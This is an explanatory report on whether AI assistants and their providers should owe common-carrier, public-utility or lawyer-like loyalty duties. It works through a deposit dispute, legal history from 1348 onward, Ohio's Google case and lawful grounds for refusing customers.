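# Common-carrier and public-utility duties as a model for AI assistants

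## The question, and the duties of carriers and utilities

A common carrier is a business that carries people, goods or messages for the public and must accept all customers on equal terms. Railways, ferries and telephone networks are the usual examples. A public utility is a business that supplies an essential service, such as power or water, under public rules on access, price and quality. Law professors, journalists and at least one chief executive now apply these terms to AI assistants, which are AI systems that users talk to or delegate tasks to. Unlike a railway, an assistant writes and advises, so the business providing it may owe customers more than equal treatment.

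Suppose a tenant moves out of a flat and the landlord keeps the $1,800 deposit, citing damage to the floor. The tenant asks an AI assistant for a letter demanding the money back. That evening, the landlord asks the same assistant for a letter explaining why the tenant will not get it back.

A postal service would charge both parties the same postage and deliver both letters without favouring either side. A lawyer would take one of the two parties as a client, look for the strongest honest case that person has, and leave the other to find their own lawyer. The assistant is open to nearly anyone, like the postal service, but it also chooses the words, as a lawyer does.

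A lawyer owes a client loyalty, which is the duty to act for the client's interests within a task, and not for the lawyer's own or a rival's. A fiduciary is someone, such as a lawyer or a trustee, whom the law binds to loyalty and care towards another. Partiality is broader and means giving one side's interests more weight than the other's, whether or not any duty calls for it. A lawyer ought to be partial to the client, but a referee should not be partial to either side.

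A postal service that treats its customers equally is also neutral between them. An AI assistant can treat its users equally without being neutral. If it writes the landlord and the tenant each the most persuasive honest letter that the facts allow, it treats them equally but takes each one's side in turn. If it gives each of them a balanced note on the arguments for both sides, its treatment is equal and neutral, but neither user asked for a balanced note. A forceful letter for the landlord and a weak one for the tenant would be neither equal nor neutral. A rule that everyone must get the same service therefore does not settle how far the assistant should take its user's side.

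### What carriers and utilities owe

Legislatures and courts have put the duties together differently from one industry to the next, but five of them recur.

- The business must accept every customer unless a recognised ground for refusal applies, an obligation that lawyers call the duty to serve.
- It must charge prices that are reasonable in themselves and equal for customers who want the same service in the same circumstances.
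- It must give adequate service, so that the trains run and the water is fit to drink even where customers have nowhere else to go.
- It must take care of what customers entrust to it, and a carrier that loses a parcel has to answer for the loss.
- If it carries messages, it must deliver the words the customer handed in and must not edit, delay or withhold them because of their content.

An intermediary that follows the rule about messages is a conduit, meaning it passes on a customer's message without choosing or changing the content. The rule does not apply to a water company. It is also the hardest of the five to transfer to an assistant, because the tenant has given the assistant a grievance and a few facts rather than a finished letter to deliver.

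The duty to offer equal terms forbids undue discrimination, which is treating similarly situated customers differently without a justification the law accepts. It has never required identical terms, so a factory that draws power steadily through the night may pay less per unit than a household because it costs less to supply. Applying the rule therefore depends largely on who counts as similarly situated. The tenant and the landlord plainly are when they use the post, since each wants an envelope carried across town. When they use an assistant, they make the same kind of request but have opposite aims, and it is less clear what giving them the same thing would mean.

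The purposes behind these duties help explain why loyalty is not among them. Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, sorts the aims of public utility law into three groups. The first is industrial policy, such as building a network across a whole territory and keeping it reliable. The second is fair commercial practice, which includes preventing high prices, poor service and discrimination between similarly situated users. The third is social goals, such as universal access and the health of democracy. Loyalty to the individual customer appears in none of these groups, perhaps because the businesses he describes tend to be "means to other ends". A power company supplies electricity for both a tenant's and a landlord's printer, but it doesn't help write the letters they print. Its customers have needed it to keep the current on and not overcharge them, rather than to take their side.

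Like a carrier or utility, an assistant helps people pursue other ends, but it is much more directly involved in achieving them. It may suggest which facts a tenant should present first, or warn a landlord that a scratched floor will not justify keeping the whole deposit.

### The layers of an AI service, and two places where duties fall

The tenant sees one product, but it has several layers. At the bottom is a foundation model, a general AI model on which companies build assistants and other applications. Above it is often an API, the interface through which outside developers send requests to the model and pay for the answers. At the top is the assistant. When the tenant types a request, the application typically adds its own instructions, such as a tone to adopt or subjects to avoid, and sends the whole text to the model. It then displays the model's reply. The provider is the company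 that runs the model and decides who may use it. It may own every layer, as OpenAI does with its assistant ChatGPT, or an outside developer may own the top layer and pay to use the rest.

The difference matters when someone alleges discrimination. A letting agency might build a deposit-letter tool on a provider's API and open it only to landlords. Tenants could not use the tool, even though the provider had sold the agency access on the same terms it offers every developer. A duty to accept all comers would open the tool to tenants only if it applied at the top layer, to the agency, and not just to the provider at the API. Sitaraman therefore asks separately which layers of AI warrant regulation and which tools of public utility law suit each one. The proposal that "AI should be a utility" is too vague to assess until its author names a layer.

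A further division, between admitting customers and serving them, cuts across the layers and matters more for the deposit case. The provider handles admission: it opens and closes accounts, sets prices and usage limits, and decides in which countries to operate. The assistant serves customers the provider has already admitted. A provider that closed tenants' accounts would fail at admission, and an investigator would look for evidence in account data and terms of service. An assistant that served both tenants and landlords but wrote weaker letters for tenants would fail in its conduct. The provider's admission records wouldn't show this failure, so an investigator would have to send matched requests and compare the answers.

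An assistant is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. Saying that it "owes" a user something is shorthand for a standard of conduct that someone has to build into it through training and instructions, and that a company would answer for. The provider may be responsible both for building in the standard and for answering for it, but these are different responsibilities, and a company can meet either one while neglecting the other.

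Of the carrier's five duties, acceptance and pricing concern admission, and the rule against meddling with the message concerns conduct. Adequate service and care for what customers entrust to the carrier concern both, since a provider can give a group of users too little capacity and an assistant can handle their affairs badly.

Care became a much more concrete matter in September 2026, when OpenAI introduced agents called dots, which run continuously and act without a prompt. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that they can watch a user's email and calendar for changes the user may have missed, sign in to websites with the user's passwords, and pay for purchases once the user has confirmed each payment. Such an agent might alert a tenant to an email in which the landlord promised to return the deposit by a date that has now passed.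 To pick out that email, the agent must judge what matters to the tenant, and a conduit makes no such judgement.

### Why the comparison has come up now

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known version of the comparison on 11 March 2026, at the investment firm BlackRock's infrastructure summit in Washington. He expected OpenAI to sell intelligence much as utilities sell power and water, so that customers would pay for the amount they used and could put it to any purpose they liked, according to The Blaze's *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter*. The second part is close to the idea of a conduit, since a water company does not ask customers what they use the water for.

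In the rest of his remarks, Altman warned that if there is too little computing capacity, the price will climb and AI "kind of goes to rich people", or else society will start making central planning decisions about who gets it, which he thinks almost always go badly. His remedy was to greatly increase supply. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he told the same audience the ultimate goal was AI "too cheap to meter". Public utility law, though, consists largely of public decisions about who gets a service and on what terms. Altman borrowed the idea of metered service but left out regulation, and nothing in the reported remarks commits OpenAI to serving everyone.

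Others have used "utility" to mean regulation. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (July 2025) compares foundation models to electrical infrastructure and calls for regulating them accordingly. South Korea is taking a different approach with its "AI for All" programme. *Can AI be a public utility?* (Han, 2026) reported in September 2026 that groups of companies led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao would offer general-purpose assistants free of charge and without usage limits, with the full launch planned for December. The government is supplying up to 512 advanced Nvidia processors in the first year and plans to cover operating costs from 2027. Observers abroad called this a public utility, but public provision of assistants is a different instrument from placing duties on private companies that already have the customers.

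The government's reasons do concern those companies. It argues that Koreans who rely on the free versions of foreign services remain exposed to usage restrictions and price rises. TechRadar's *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’* adds that private firms decide what limits to put on free versions and even whether to keep offering them. *Access to Generative AI* (2026), by Chen, Ziad Reslan and Kim Malfacini, makes the similar point that access to a technology often starts as a privilege and becomes a right once people without it can no longer take a meaningful part in society.

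These arguments matter more because so many people use ChatGPT. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users at its developer conference on 29 September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), and at a briefing on 2 December it said there were more than 1.2 billion, of whom over 100 million pay. If each user is a separate person, 1.2 billion is roughly one person in seven worldwide. The count was 100 million in November 2023 and 400 million in February 2025, according to OpenAI announcements listed in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Only about one weekly user in twelve pays, so most people who use ChatGPT do so on terms that OpenAI could change without breaking a paid agreement.

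These are the company's own numbers, and they count users without showing how much each one depends on ChatGPT. Someone who asked for one recipe last week counts the same as someone who drafts every official letter with the assistant's help, but only the second would be in difficulty if OpenAI closed the account. ChatGPT also has large competitors. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* gives about a billion monthly users for Google's Gemini app and more than a billion for Meta AI, with the caution that monthly and weekly counts are not comparable. A tenant turned away by one provider could probably go to another, which weakens the analogy with a town's only water company.

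Nearly all of this debate is about who is admitted, at what price, and with what limits, whereas the deposit dispute starts after both parties have been admitted.

### Three possible answers

One answer is that an assistant should owe service without discrimination rather than loyalty. A tenant and a landlord would get the same even-handed help, perhaps a plain letter stating the facts and the relevant law, and neither could complain that the assistant had sided with the other. This is more attractive at scale, because if an assistant with a billion users takes its user's side in every dispute, people may end up with more forceful letters but just as many disputes. But neutrality is harder on the tenant when the landlord can afford a lawyer, because the landlord gets loyal help elsewhere while the tenant may have only the assistant.

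The opposite answer is to require only loyalty. The assistant works for its user, as a lawyer works for a client, and the provider chooses its customers as freely as most businesses do. This fits the newer agents well, since few people would give their passwords and payment details to an agent that was neutral between them and the shop. But loyalty protects only people who have an assistant. A provider could sign a contract with a landlords' association, refuse to serve tenants, and still serve every remaining user loyally.

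The remaining possibility is to require both the carrier's duties and the lawyer's duties, but at different stages so that they do not conflict. The provider would have to accept the tenant and the landlord on equal terms, and the assistant would then take each person's side when working on that person's task, much as an English barrister must accept any suitable case and then argue it for the client. But a barrister never acts for both parties to the same dispute, whereas here one company's system would write both letters. It would have to keep what the tenant disclosed out of the landlord's draft and put equal skill into both letters, even if the landlord pays for a better tier.

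## Which businesses must serve everyone, and whether AI assistants are among them

Suppose the provider closes the tenant's account halfway through the deposit dispute. Most businesses may turn customers away for any reason that discrimination law does not forbid. The law of carriers and utilities would help the tenant only if the provider were a business that must serve everyone. Since the Middle Ages, courts and legislatures have used at least five tests to decide which businesses have this duty, and the tests give different answers for an AI assistant.

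### Offering to serve the public

In 1348 a ferryman on the Humber overloaded his boat with horses, and a customer's mare died. Under the usual rules the royal courts could not help, because the customer had no sealed contract and the ferryman had used no force, but the judge found for the customer. Ray's *Off the Rails*, a history of common carrier law, places the case at the start of a line of English cases that held people liable for tasks they had taken on and done badly. A customer normally had to prove a specific promise, but if the defendant practised a trade for the public at large, courts treated the public offer as the promise. Lawyers call presenting oneself as willing to serve the public "holding out."

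The ferryman had breached a duty to take care, which applied to more trades than the duty to accept everyone. Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that an innkeeper who hangs out a sign has promised to take in travellers, so a traveller turned away without good reason can sue. In 1694, an English court had already held a carrier liable for refusing goods. Surgeons and tailors had once been "public callings" too, but by the nineteenth century only carriers and innkeepers still had to serve everyone.

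Judges justified the innkeeper's duty by travellers' vulnerability. When an English innkeeper in 1835 tried to defend turning away a man who arrived after midnight, the court replied that travellers most need a bed late at night. In 1849 a Georgia court declined to treat a health resort as an inn, because its guests stayed for a season and could make arrangements in advance. Yet Ray finds no sign that courts ever excused an innkeeper because another inn was nearby. The duty came from the innkeeper's offer to the public and applied even without a monopoly.

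In an English case from 1850, a merchant had lost a cargo of figs when a steamer ran down the barge carrying it, and the court had to decide whether the bargeman was a common carrier. The court said that anyone who "holds himself out to carry goods for everyone as a business" is one. The test requires both a public offer and the carrying of goods.

An AI assistant comes close to meeting the first requirement. Nearly anyone can open an account, and the provider offers standard terms rather than bargaining with each customer. But the provider also reserves the right in those terms to refuse or remove people, and American judges disagree about the effect of such a clause. In the NetChoice cases, about state laws on social media, one judge thought that a platform holds itself out to the public if it offers everyone the same terms. Another court thought that a platform enforcing rules on content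 does not hold itself out to the public, because it makes individual decisions about whom and what to accept.

Reid (2024), in *Uncommon Carriage*, argues that the common-carrier test is circular, because a business must serve everyone only if it already does. A provider that expelled all landlords would no longer be serving everyone, so it would escape the rule against expelling them. Blackstone's version partly answers this, since an innkeeper takes on the duty by putting up a sign, before any traveller arrives, but a business can word its sign to leave itself room to refuse some customers. Reid accepts that commercial pressure limits such evasion. American internet providers could have escaped neutrality rules by advertising a filtered internet, but none said publicly that it wanted to, and customers would probably have been angry if one had. An AI provider seeking a billion users would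 have similar trouble advertising that it turns some people away.

The requirement to carry goods is a much bigger obstacle to treating AI assistants as common carriers. An assistant doesn't transport parcels or passengers, or lodge travellers. Courts cared about physical custody because a carrier alone with someone's goods could steal them or conspire with thieves. In 1894 the US Supreme Court held that telegraph companies were not strictly liable for messages as carriers are for goods, partly because a message can't be embezzled.

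OpenAI's dots agents can hold a user's passwords and make payments, which creates something like the old carriers' opportunity for theft, more so than the telegraph did. That may be a good reason to impose a strict duty of care on the companies that run such agents. But passwords still aren't goods as the old cases define them, so an assistant meets the traditional test's requirement of being offered to the public but not its requirement of carrying goods.

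### Using the state's powers

Water companies and railways, by contrast, acquired their duties because they held monopolies. In 1810 an English court ruled that the London Dock Company must charge reasonable rates because it had the exclusive legal right to store certain imported wines. The judge, Lord Ellenborough, reasoned that a company that takes the benefit of a monopoly must also accept the duty that comes with it. The duty might end if the Crown let other warehouses store those wines.

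American courts extended this reasoning to eminent domain, the government's power to take private land for public use. In 1849 a Massachusetts court considered a company that had permission to take land for an aqueduct. Its charter did not require it to supply every household that applied, but the court held that refusing anyone would abuse the privilege. Pennsylvania judges said in 1855 that a railway built on land taken from others must serve everyone alike, but one built entirely on its owner's land need not. Public funding could have the same effect. In 1869 a Nevada court upheld a tax to fund a private railway because the railway was obliged to carry all comers.

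Ray concludes that common carrier law has always covered two separate categories of business. The first consists of innkeepers and businesses that hold themselves out to carry goods or people, which must serve everyone and take strict care of what is in their custody. The second consists of businesses that accept a franchise, meaning a privilege that only the state can grant, such as a legal monopoly, a right of way or public funding. These must serve everyone at reasonable rates. Railways belonged to both categories, which made it easy to forget that there were two. Telegraph companies belonged only to the second, since they needed public rights of way for their wires but did not take custody of goods. Ray thinks no single definition has ever covered every carrier, though modern courts sometimes look for one.

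It is doubtful at best that AI assistants belong on the franchise track. No American government has given an AI provider the exclusive right to sell answers. Data centres depend on power lines and cables that cross public land, but the companies that own the lines usually hold the rights of way, and they already owe duties of their own. Providers also receive other government support, which might be a reason for them to owe the public something in return. Ray rejects a similar argument about the statutory immunity that protects social media companies from many lawsuits over users' posts. He says a franchise gives a particular company an advantage over its rivals, whereas the immunity covers a whole industry. By the same reasoning, a tax break open to every AI company would not count as a franchise. There would be a stronger case for counting land that a state had seized for one named provider's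 data centre.

The franchise reasoning fits South Korea's free assistants better than ChatGPT because the state is helping to pay for them, much as Nevada's taxpayers once paid for a railway. American common law does not apply in South Korea, but there too the public may expect access in return for its money. This reasoning does not extend to a provider that raised its money privately.

### Mattering to the whole community

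The US Supreme Court loosened the test in *Munn v. Illinois* in 1876. Illinois had capped the prices that Chicago warehouses could charge for storing grain, and the owners argued that the state had no right to set prices for private property. The Court upheld the cap, reasoning that property takes on a public interest when its owner uses it in a way that affects "the community at large".

By that standard an assistant with more than a billion weekly users easily qualifies, but so does almost any business. Ray argues that the Court took the phrase "affected with a public interest" from the London Dock case and discarded the legal monopoly that had given it a definite meaning. Justice Field had made the same objection in his dissent. In 1934 the Supreme Court said that the phrase meant only that a business was subject to the state's ordinary power to regulate. Meeting the standard therefore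 shows that a legislature may regulate AI assistants, which few American lawyers would now dispute on economic grounds alone, but not that a provider already has to accept the tenant.

### Market power

Another idea, supported on both the American left and right, is that a business should serve everyone when its customers have nowhere else to go. This describes existing law poorly, since innkeepers with competitors still owed the duty. Reid points out that American companies with monopolies or near-monopolies in eyeglasses, office supplies and sweets owe no such duty. Ray adds that even where a water company was a natural monopoly, its duty came from its franchise. Market power works much better as a reason to pass a new law, and Reid accepts it as one.

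A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all the demand more cheaply than two or more could. Tejas Narechania, in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), argued that markets for AI applications can be natural monopolies. A developer spends heavily on building a system and little on each further use, and data from existing users can improve the system and attract new users. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek reached a similar view of the most capable foundation models in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023). They recommended that competition authorities keep the market open to new entrants and that regulators set standards for the leading models, including nondiscrimination standards.

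Spending figures only partly support the concern. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that holds a stake in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. With 88% of spending going to three companies, the market is concentrated. But Menlo had put OpenAI's share at 50% in 2023, so the leader lost nearly half its share in two years, which does not happen to a town's water company.

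Customers seem to move less readily than those changes suggest. In a Menlo survey from July 2025, only 11% of business teams had switched provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider. But many large buyers use several providers at once, so they can shift work between them without leaving any. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found in 2025 that 37% of the companies it surveyed were using five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier.

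Prices have also fallen, which is hard to reconcile with a settled monopoly. Stanford University's AI Index calculated in 2025 that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The comparison holds quality fixed at an old level, so it is a poor guide to what the newest models cost. The leading companies also face competition from open models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If the leading provider raised its prices or expelled a group of customers, another company could offer those customers something nearly as good.

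Most of this evidence concerns businesses buying models, whose position differs from the tenant's. The tenant can sign up with a rival assistant in minutes but may lose the record of the dispute. A user who has given an agent years of email and a set of passwords would lose more. The difficulty of switching could give a provider power over its existing users even in a market with plenty of competitors. The case for market power is therefore unproven for the market as a whole, but stronger for people who have handed over a large part of their affairs.

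### Ohio's suit against Google

The closest thing to a court test of these questions is Ohio's lawsuit over Google Search. In June 2021 the state asked a state court to declare the search engine a common carrier, alleging that Google favoured its own services in the results. A judge let the claim proceed in May 2022, according to the Ohio Attorney General's *AG Yost Gets First-Of-Its-Kind Court Decision in Google Lawsuit* (2022). Ohio lost at trial level in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats Ohio AG’s Suit to Regulate Search as Public Utility* (2025), and lost again on appeal on 8 June 2026.

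The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (2026) reproduces much of the appeal judgment. Under Ohio common law, courts consider whether a business transports other people's property and whether it offers to serve everyone alike. The judges held that Google transports nothing, because it takes a few words from a user and selects, ranks and assembles a new page of results. The court wrote that carriers "do not create the cargo they transport". An assistant that writes a deposit letter from a few facts creates even more of what it delivers than a search engine does, so its provider seems to have a stronger argument than Google on this point.

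The judges also held that Google does not serve the public indifferently in the sense the doctrine requires, but their reasoning applies less well to AI assistants. They said that courts traditionally supervised a carrier's prices, and that Google charges its users nothing, so there was no price to review. Subscribers and developers do pay AI providers, and Altman's metered intelligence would give a court a price to review.

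Ohio complained about how Google treated people who were already searching, and the court noted that the state was concerned with outputs rather than refused queries. In this report's terms, Ohio sued over conduct, not admission. A person whom a provider had shut out altogether would bring a different case, closer to the old innkeeper cases, but the requirement to carry goods would still be an obstacle.

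Ohio also argued, relying on *Munn*, that Google's size and importance were enough. The court replied that *Munn* justifies legislation but does not authorise judges to impose carrier status themselves, and that treating search as carriage might conflict with federal communications policy and free-speech protections. In *Google Search Isn’t a Common Carrier (duh)*, a blog post openly scornful of the suit, law professor Goldman (2026) predicts that someone may now try the same argument on AI outputs. The ruling binds no court outside Ohio, and a judge elsewhere could define carriage more loosely. Still, anyone who brings a case over AI outputs will have to explain why composing an answer is more like carriage than ranking links is.

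### Naming the business in a statute

A legislature can avoid most of these difficulties by naming the businesses it wants to cover. Congress did so in several laws, none of which depended on a general theory of what a carrier is. It put interstate railways under carrier rules in 1887, oil pipelines in 1906, and telegraph and telephone companies in 1910. The Communications Act of 1934 kept these rules for telephones and expressly excluded radio broadcasters.

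As computers began to use telephone lines, federal regulators separated the basic transmission of messages from services that process the data. In 1996, Congress adopted a version of this distinction, separating regulated "telecommunications services" from "information services." The Ohio court placed search engines among the information services. An AI assistant takes in a request and returns new text, so it appears to belong in that category too. The court also observed that the state legislature had not extended carrier or utility duties to search engines or similar services.

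The European Union's Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law on very large online platforms, comes closer to naming AI assistants. It covers "virtual assistants" alongside search engines and app stores, and defines them as software that handles demands, tasks or questions and, based on those, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. An agent that signs in to websites and makes purchases fits this definition much better than a chat window that only drafts letters, which may fall outside it.

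A listed service carries no duties until the European Commission designates the company that runs it as a "gatekeeper" for that service. The Act presumes that a company qualifies if it meets tests of financial size and its service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and 10,000 business users a year. The first designations, in September 2023, included no virtual assistants. A designated gatekeeper may not rank its own products above those of rivals, which is close to what Ohio wanted from Google. But the Act does not require a gatekeeper to accept every member of the public, so a company designated for its assistant could still close the tenant's account.

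### Whether there is a single doctrine

Reid argues from this history that no general law of common carriage exists. He says people who invoke one fail to separate three questions: which businesses are carriers, what rules apply to them, and how far the constitution allows those rules. The answers have differed for telegraphs, telephones, cable television and internet access. He thinks calling a business a common carrier usually amounts to announcing an intention to regulate it.

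Ray and Reid disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ray draws mostly on cases from before 1868, when courts imposed the duties themselves, while Reid studies communications law after the Civil War, when legislatures increasingly wrote a separate scheme for each industry. It is quite possible that the old common law had two clear tests and modern statutes follow none. Neither argument gives a court good grounds for declaring an AI assistant provider a carrier today.

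Sitaraman takes a looser view, in which policymakers added businesses to the class by analogy with existing members rather than by a checklist. Blacksmiths, slaughterhouses and insurers all belonged at one time or another. Besides being means to other ends, members tend to sell services rather than goods that customers can resell. They also tend to operate where competition works poorly. That may be because one or a few firms can supply everyone most efficiently, because a service gains value as more people join, because customers cannot easily leave, or because firms in the same industry have to connect to one another.

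An assistant shares several of these features. It too is a means to other ends, and its users cannot stockpile or resell its services. It fits the features related to competition less well. A telephone is useless if nobody else has one, but an assistant doesn't write a better letter for a tenant because a billion other people use it. Rival assistants also don't need to connect to one another the way postal services do. High development costs and the difficulty of moving one's records are better reasons to count assistants among the businesses that must serve everyone. The costs come mainly from the foundation model and the records are held mainly by the assistant, so different rules may be justified for each.

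Ray would object that a list of relevant features lets a court reach almost any result. This is a serious objection to using family resemblance in a lawsuit, because the provider deserves to know its duties in advance. The objection is weaker for a legislature, which can weigh many considerations and then write a definite rule. Reid wants lawmakers to start from the particular problem they hope to solve, and Sitaraman's features are useful for that because each corresponds to a different way customers can be harmed.

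### Being a carrier and deserving to become one

Under current American law, the tenant whose account was closed would probably lose a claim that the provider is a common carrier, because the provider carries no goods, holds no obvious franchise and isn't named in any carrier statute. Whether legislatures should change the law is a separate question. Congress named telephone companies as common carriers in 1910, although they didn't carry goods either.

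Before imposing a duty to serve, a legislature would need to know how many people depend on an assistant for things that matter, what they lose when a provider shuts them out, and how quickly they can find a substitute. The evidence on substitutes currently weighs against such a duty. The case for one would become much stronger if switching became very disruptive, perhaps because people relied on agents for so much of their lives. A legislature might also choose a narrower remedy, such as a right to move records to another assistant. For a tenant whose main loss is the record of a dispute, that right could do more good than requiring one provider to keep the account open.

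## The duty to accept customers and the lawful grounds for refusal

Even if a legislature designates AI providers as businesses that must serve everyone, the provider could still win the tenant's lawsuit over the closed account. American carriers and utilities have always lawfully turned some customers away, and even complete monopolies have done so. Sitaraman's *Deplatforming* (2023) traces these exclusions through inns, the post, telephones, railways, airlines, electricity and banking. It finds that courts and regulators judged whether each refusal was reasonable, and that there was neither an absolute duty to serve nor an absolute right to exclude.

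### The steps of a claim

A court would first ask whether the tenant wanted something the provider offers. A business probably doesn't have to create a new service to suit a customer. In the nineteenth-century Express Cases, parcel companies wanted railways to give them special accommodation in railcars. The US Supreme Court sided with the railways, although state supreme courts tended to favor the parcel companies. A deposit letter is ordinary work for a general assistant, so the tenant would pass this step. A user who wanted the provider to build a custom system for filing court papers probably would not.

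The tenant must also be ready to pay the usual charge. That charge has to be reasonable, because a business could otherwise exclude anyone it disliked by setting a price they could not pay. If the provider offers a free version to the public, a tenant who asks for it has nothing to pay. The duty also applies only if the provider has room and no recognised ground for refusing.

If the refusal was wrongful, the last step is a remedy. In the early nineteenth century, an excluded customer sued afterwards, and a court decided whether the exclusion was reasonable. A later lawsuit would do little for a tenant who is refused help with a deposit hearing next week. Regulators eventually required some businesses to address disputes sooner. American electricity customers, for example, now generally have a right to a hearing before their power is cut off.

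Users of AI tools may struggle to get a hearing in court. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, a large study of the contracts for widely available tools, reports terms that limit access to adjudication and eliminate long-established legal claims. Some require arbitration, a private hearing in place of a court. A statute creating a duty to serve would have to override such terms, or users would have no practical way to enforce their right to service.

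### The grounds that courts and legislatures accepted

Lack of room is the oldest and simplest ground for refusal. An English judge wrote in 1701 that an innkeeper must accept all kinds of people until the inn is full. Joseph Story, a US Supreme Court justice and treatise writer, applied the same rule to full coaches.

Story also thought a carrier could refuse goods that exposed it to "extraordinary danger". After the Civil War, Congress banned poisons and explosives from the mail. The danger need not be certain, since most parcels of explosives would arrive without going off. Federal law now requires airlines to refuse any passenger who will not consent to a search for weapons.

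Disorderly conduct could also justify refusing a customer. In 1837 a New Hampshire court sided with an innkeeper who had excluded a stagecoach driver with a record of altercations, and said the innkeeper did not have to wait for another fight to start. In a Massachusetts case of 1939, a drunk man on a streetcar pushed another passenger, who broke her leg. The court held that a jury could find the company negligent for carrying him, so a carrier could be liable for accepting a customer as well as for refusing one.

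Non-payment justifies cutting off most services, but not always at once or completely. In 1978 the Utah Supreme Court stopped a telephone company from disconnecting a customer's home line over a debt on a business line. From 15 November to 15 March, Massachusetts utilities may not cut off services that heat people's homes. Utilities have had to do more before disconnecting a customer over a debt when the customer had more to lose.

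The remaining ground is unlawful use. In 1940 a federal court in Ohio upheld Western Union's decision to cut off a customer who was wiring racetrack information to illegal bookmakers. The court said the company would have had to stop serving him even if its terms had not mentioned illegal activity. But in 1945 a New York court said a telephone company could not refuse service on mere suspicion, or because a customer was involved in crimes unrelated to the telephone.

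A business could also set its own rules. In 1858 a Wisconsin shopkeeper wanted gas lighting but refused to sign the local gas monopoly's terms. The state's supreme court said the company could insist on terms, then checked whether each one was reasonable. If AI providers had a duty to serve, a court could likewise ask whether a provider had a good reason to use its contractual right to close the tenant's account. The court would probably reject a clause that let the provider close any account for any reason.

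A carrier could not lawfully refuse passengers because it disliked them. An 1857 railroad treatise said that companies could not refuse passengers because of their occupation, race, place of birth, politics or religion. In an 1880 federal case, a railway had ejected a Black woman from the ladies' car and called her a courtesan. The judge told the jury that a carrier must take "good, bad, and indifferent" alike if they behave while travelling.

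Practice was often much worse than these statements suggest. Northern courts accepted racial segregation before the Civil War, and Southern states later required it. Some states repealed their laws on equal access to public places, which left businesses free to exclude anyone. A test of reasonableness depends heavily on what the people applying it think is reasonable, which is a good reason to list some forbidden reasons for refusal in the statute.

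### Refusing a person

In 1897 a federal court in Kentucky considered an order stopping all mail to an investment company and its officers, whom the Postmaster General accused of running an illegal lottery. The court accepted that the government could exclude fraudulent letters, but held that cutting an officer named Hoover off from the mail altogether violated due process by taking away his property right to use it. Sitaraman uses this distinction between banning conduct and banning a person throughout his account, and thinks a ban on a person needs better evidence and a way to correct mistakes.

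Closing the tenant's account bans the tenant from the service. If the tenant had asked for twenty abusive messages to send to the landlord, the assistant could refuse to write them and still help with the deposit letter. If the provider closed the account instead, the tenant would lose help with the letter too.

Repeated abuse can justify closing an account, but courts have usually wanted a warning first. In 1909 the Iowa Supreme Court let a telephone company disconnect a man who broke into his neighbours' conversations on a shared line and used indecent language, because he had carried on after the company warned him. The judges added that a company without published rules should give a customer notice and a chance to "mend his ways". By that standard, a provider that closed the tenant's account over one evening of abuse, without warning, would have acted too quickly.

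Some dangers are too urgent for a warning. Nobody expects an airline to give a violent passenger a second chance in mid-flight, and a provider that finds someone using its model to attack a hospital's computers should cut them off immediately. The provider can explain its decision and hear an appeal afterwards.

American banking shows how much harm bans can do without a proper appeal. Banks check applicants against reports from companies such as ChexSystems, which record bounced checks and unpaid overdrafts. According to research that Sitaraman cites, one flagged incident can keep a person from opening an account for five years, and correcting the record is nearly impossible. AI providers have so many users that even rare errors affect many people. If a provider with 1.2 billion users wrongly closed one account in ten thousand, it would shut out 120,000 people.

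Sitaraman describes three ways an excluded customer can regain service. The ban can expire after a set time, the customer can show that the behaviour is unlikely to recur, or the business can readmit them with restrictions. Restricted readmission would suit assistants well. A provider could let the tenant draft letters again but deny them access to an agent that sends messages by itself.

Age and identity checks exclude people less directly. Like airport searches, they apply to everyone, and anyone who can't or won't comply loses the service. The best precedent may be the regulation of telephone pornography in the 1980s. Federal regulators tried to keep children out with measures such as requiring callers to use a credit card or an access code. Congress then banned obscene and indecent telephone messages entirely. In *Sable v. FCC* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down the ban on indecent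 messages because the government could have protected children with a narrower rule.

The Constitution restricts governments, not private providers, but the reasoning in *Sable* is useful for judging what is reasonable. If a provider checks age only for sexual content, a tenant without identity papers loses access to that content but can still get help with a rental deposit. Checking age at sign-up would exclude the tenant from the whole service and do little more to protect children from sexual content.

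Excluding people by country is harder to judge. A provider that has never operated in a country has not offered its service to people there, so under the old test of holding out it has no duty to serve them. Withdrawing after people have come to depend on the service is more like a railway closing its line to a town, which American railways once needed a regulator's permission to do. A provider must refuse service when sanctions prohibit it. Federal law lets the president prohibit dealings with particular foreign people and companies after declaring an emergency.

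A provider might also decide for itself to refuse any company whose owners come from a particular country. The 1857 treatise included place of birth among the forbidden reasons, but for passengers, not corporate shareholders. The United States long refused broadcasting licences to foreign owners, partly because it feared propaganda and interference with national security. The government made that decision under public law, and a company that believed it had been wrongly refused could challenge the government. A provider that uses ownership as a proxy for danger should at least let a company show that it is not dangerous.

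### Refusing a purpose

If the tenant asks for a forged receipt for the deposit, the assistant can refuse and still write an honest letter, provided it would also refuse to forge one for the landlord. Fraud clearly falls under the unlawful-use ground. The tenant remains a customer and is refused only the forgery, which no customer has a right to demand.

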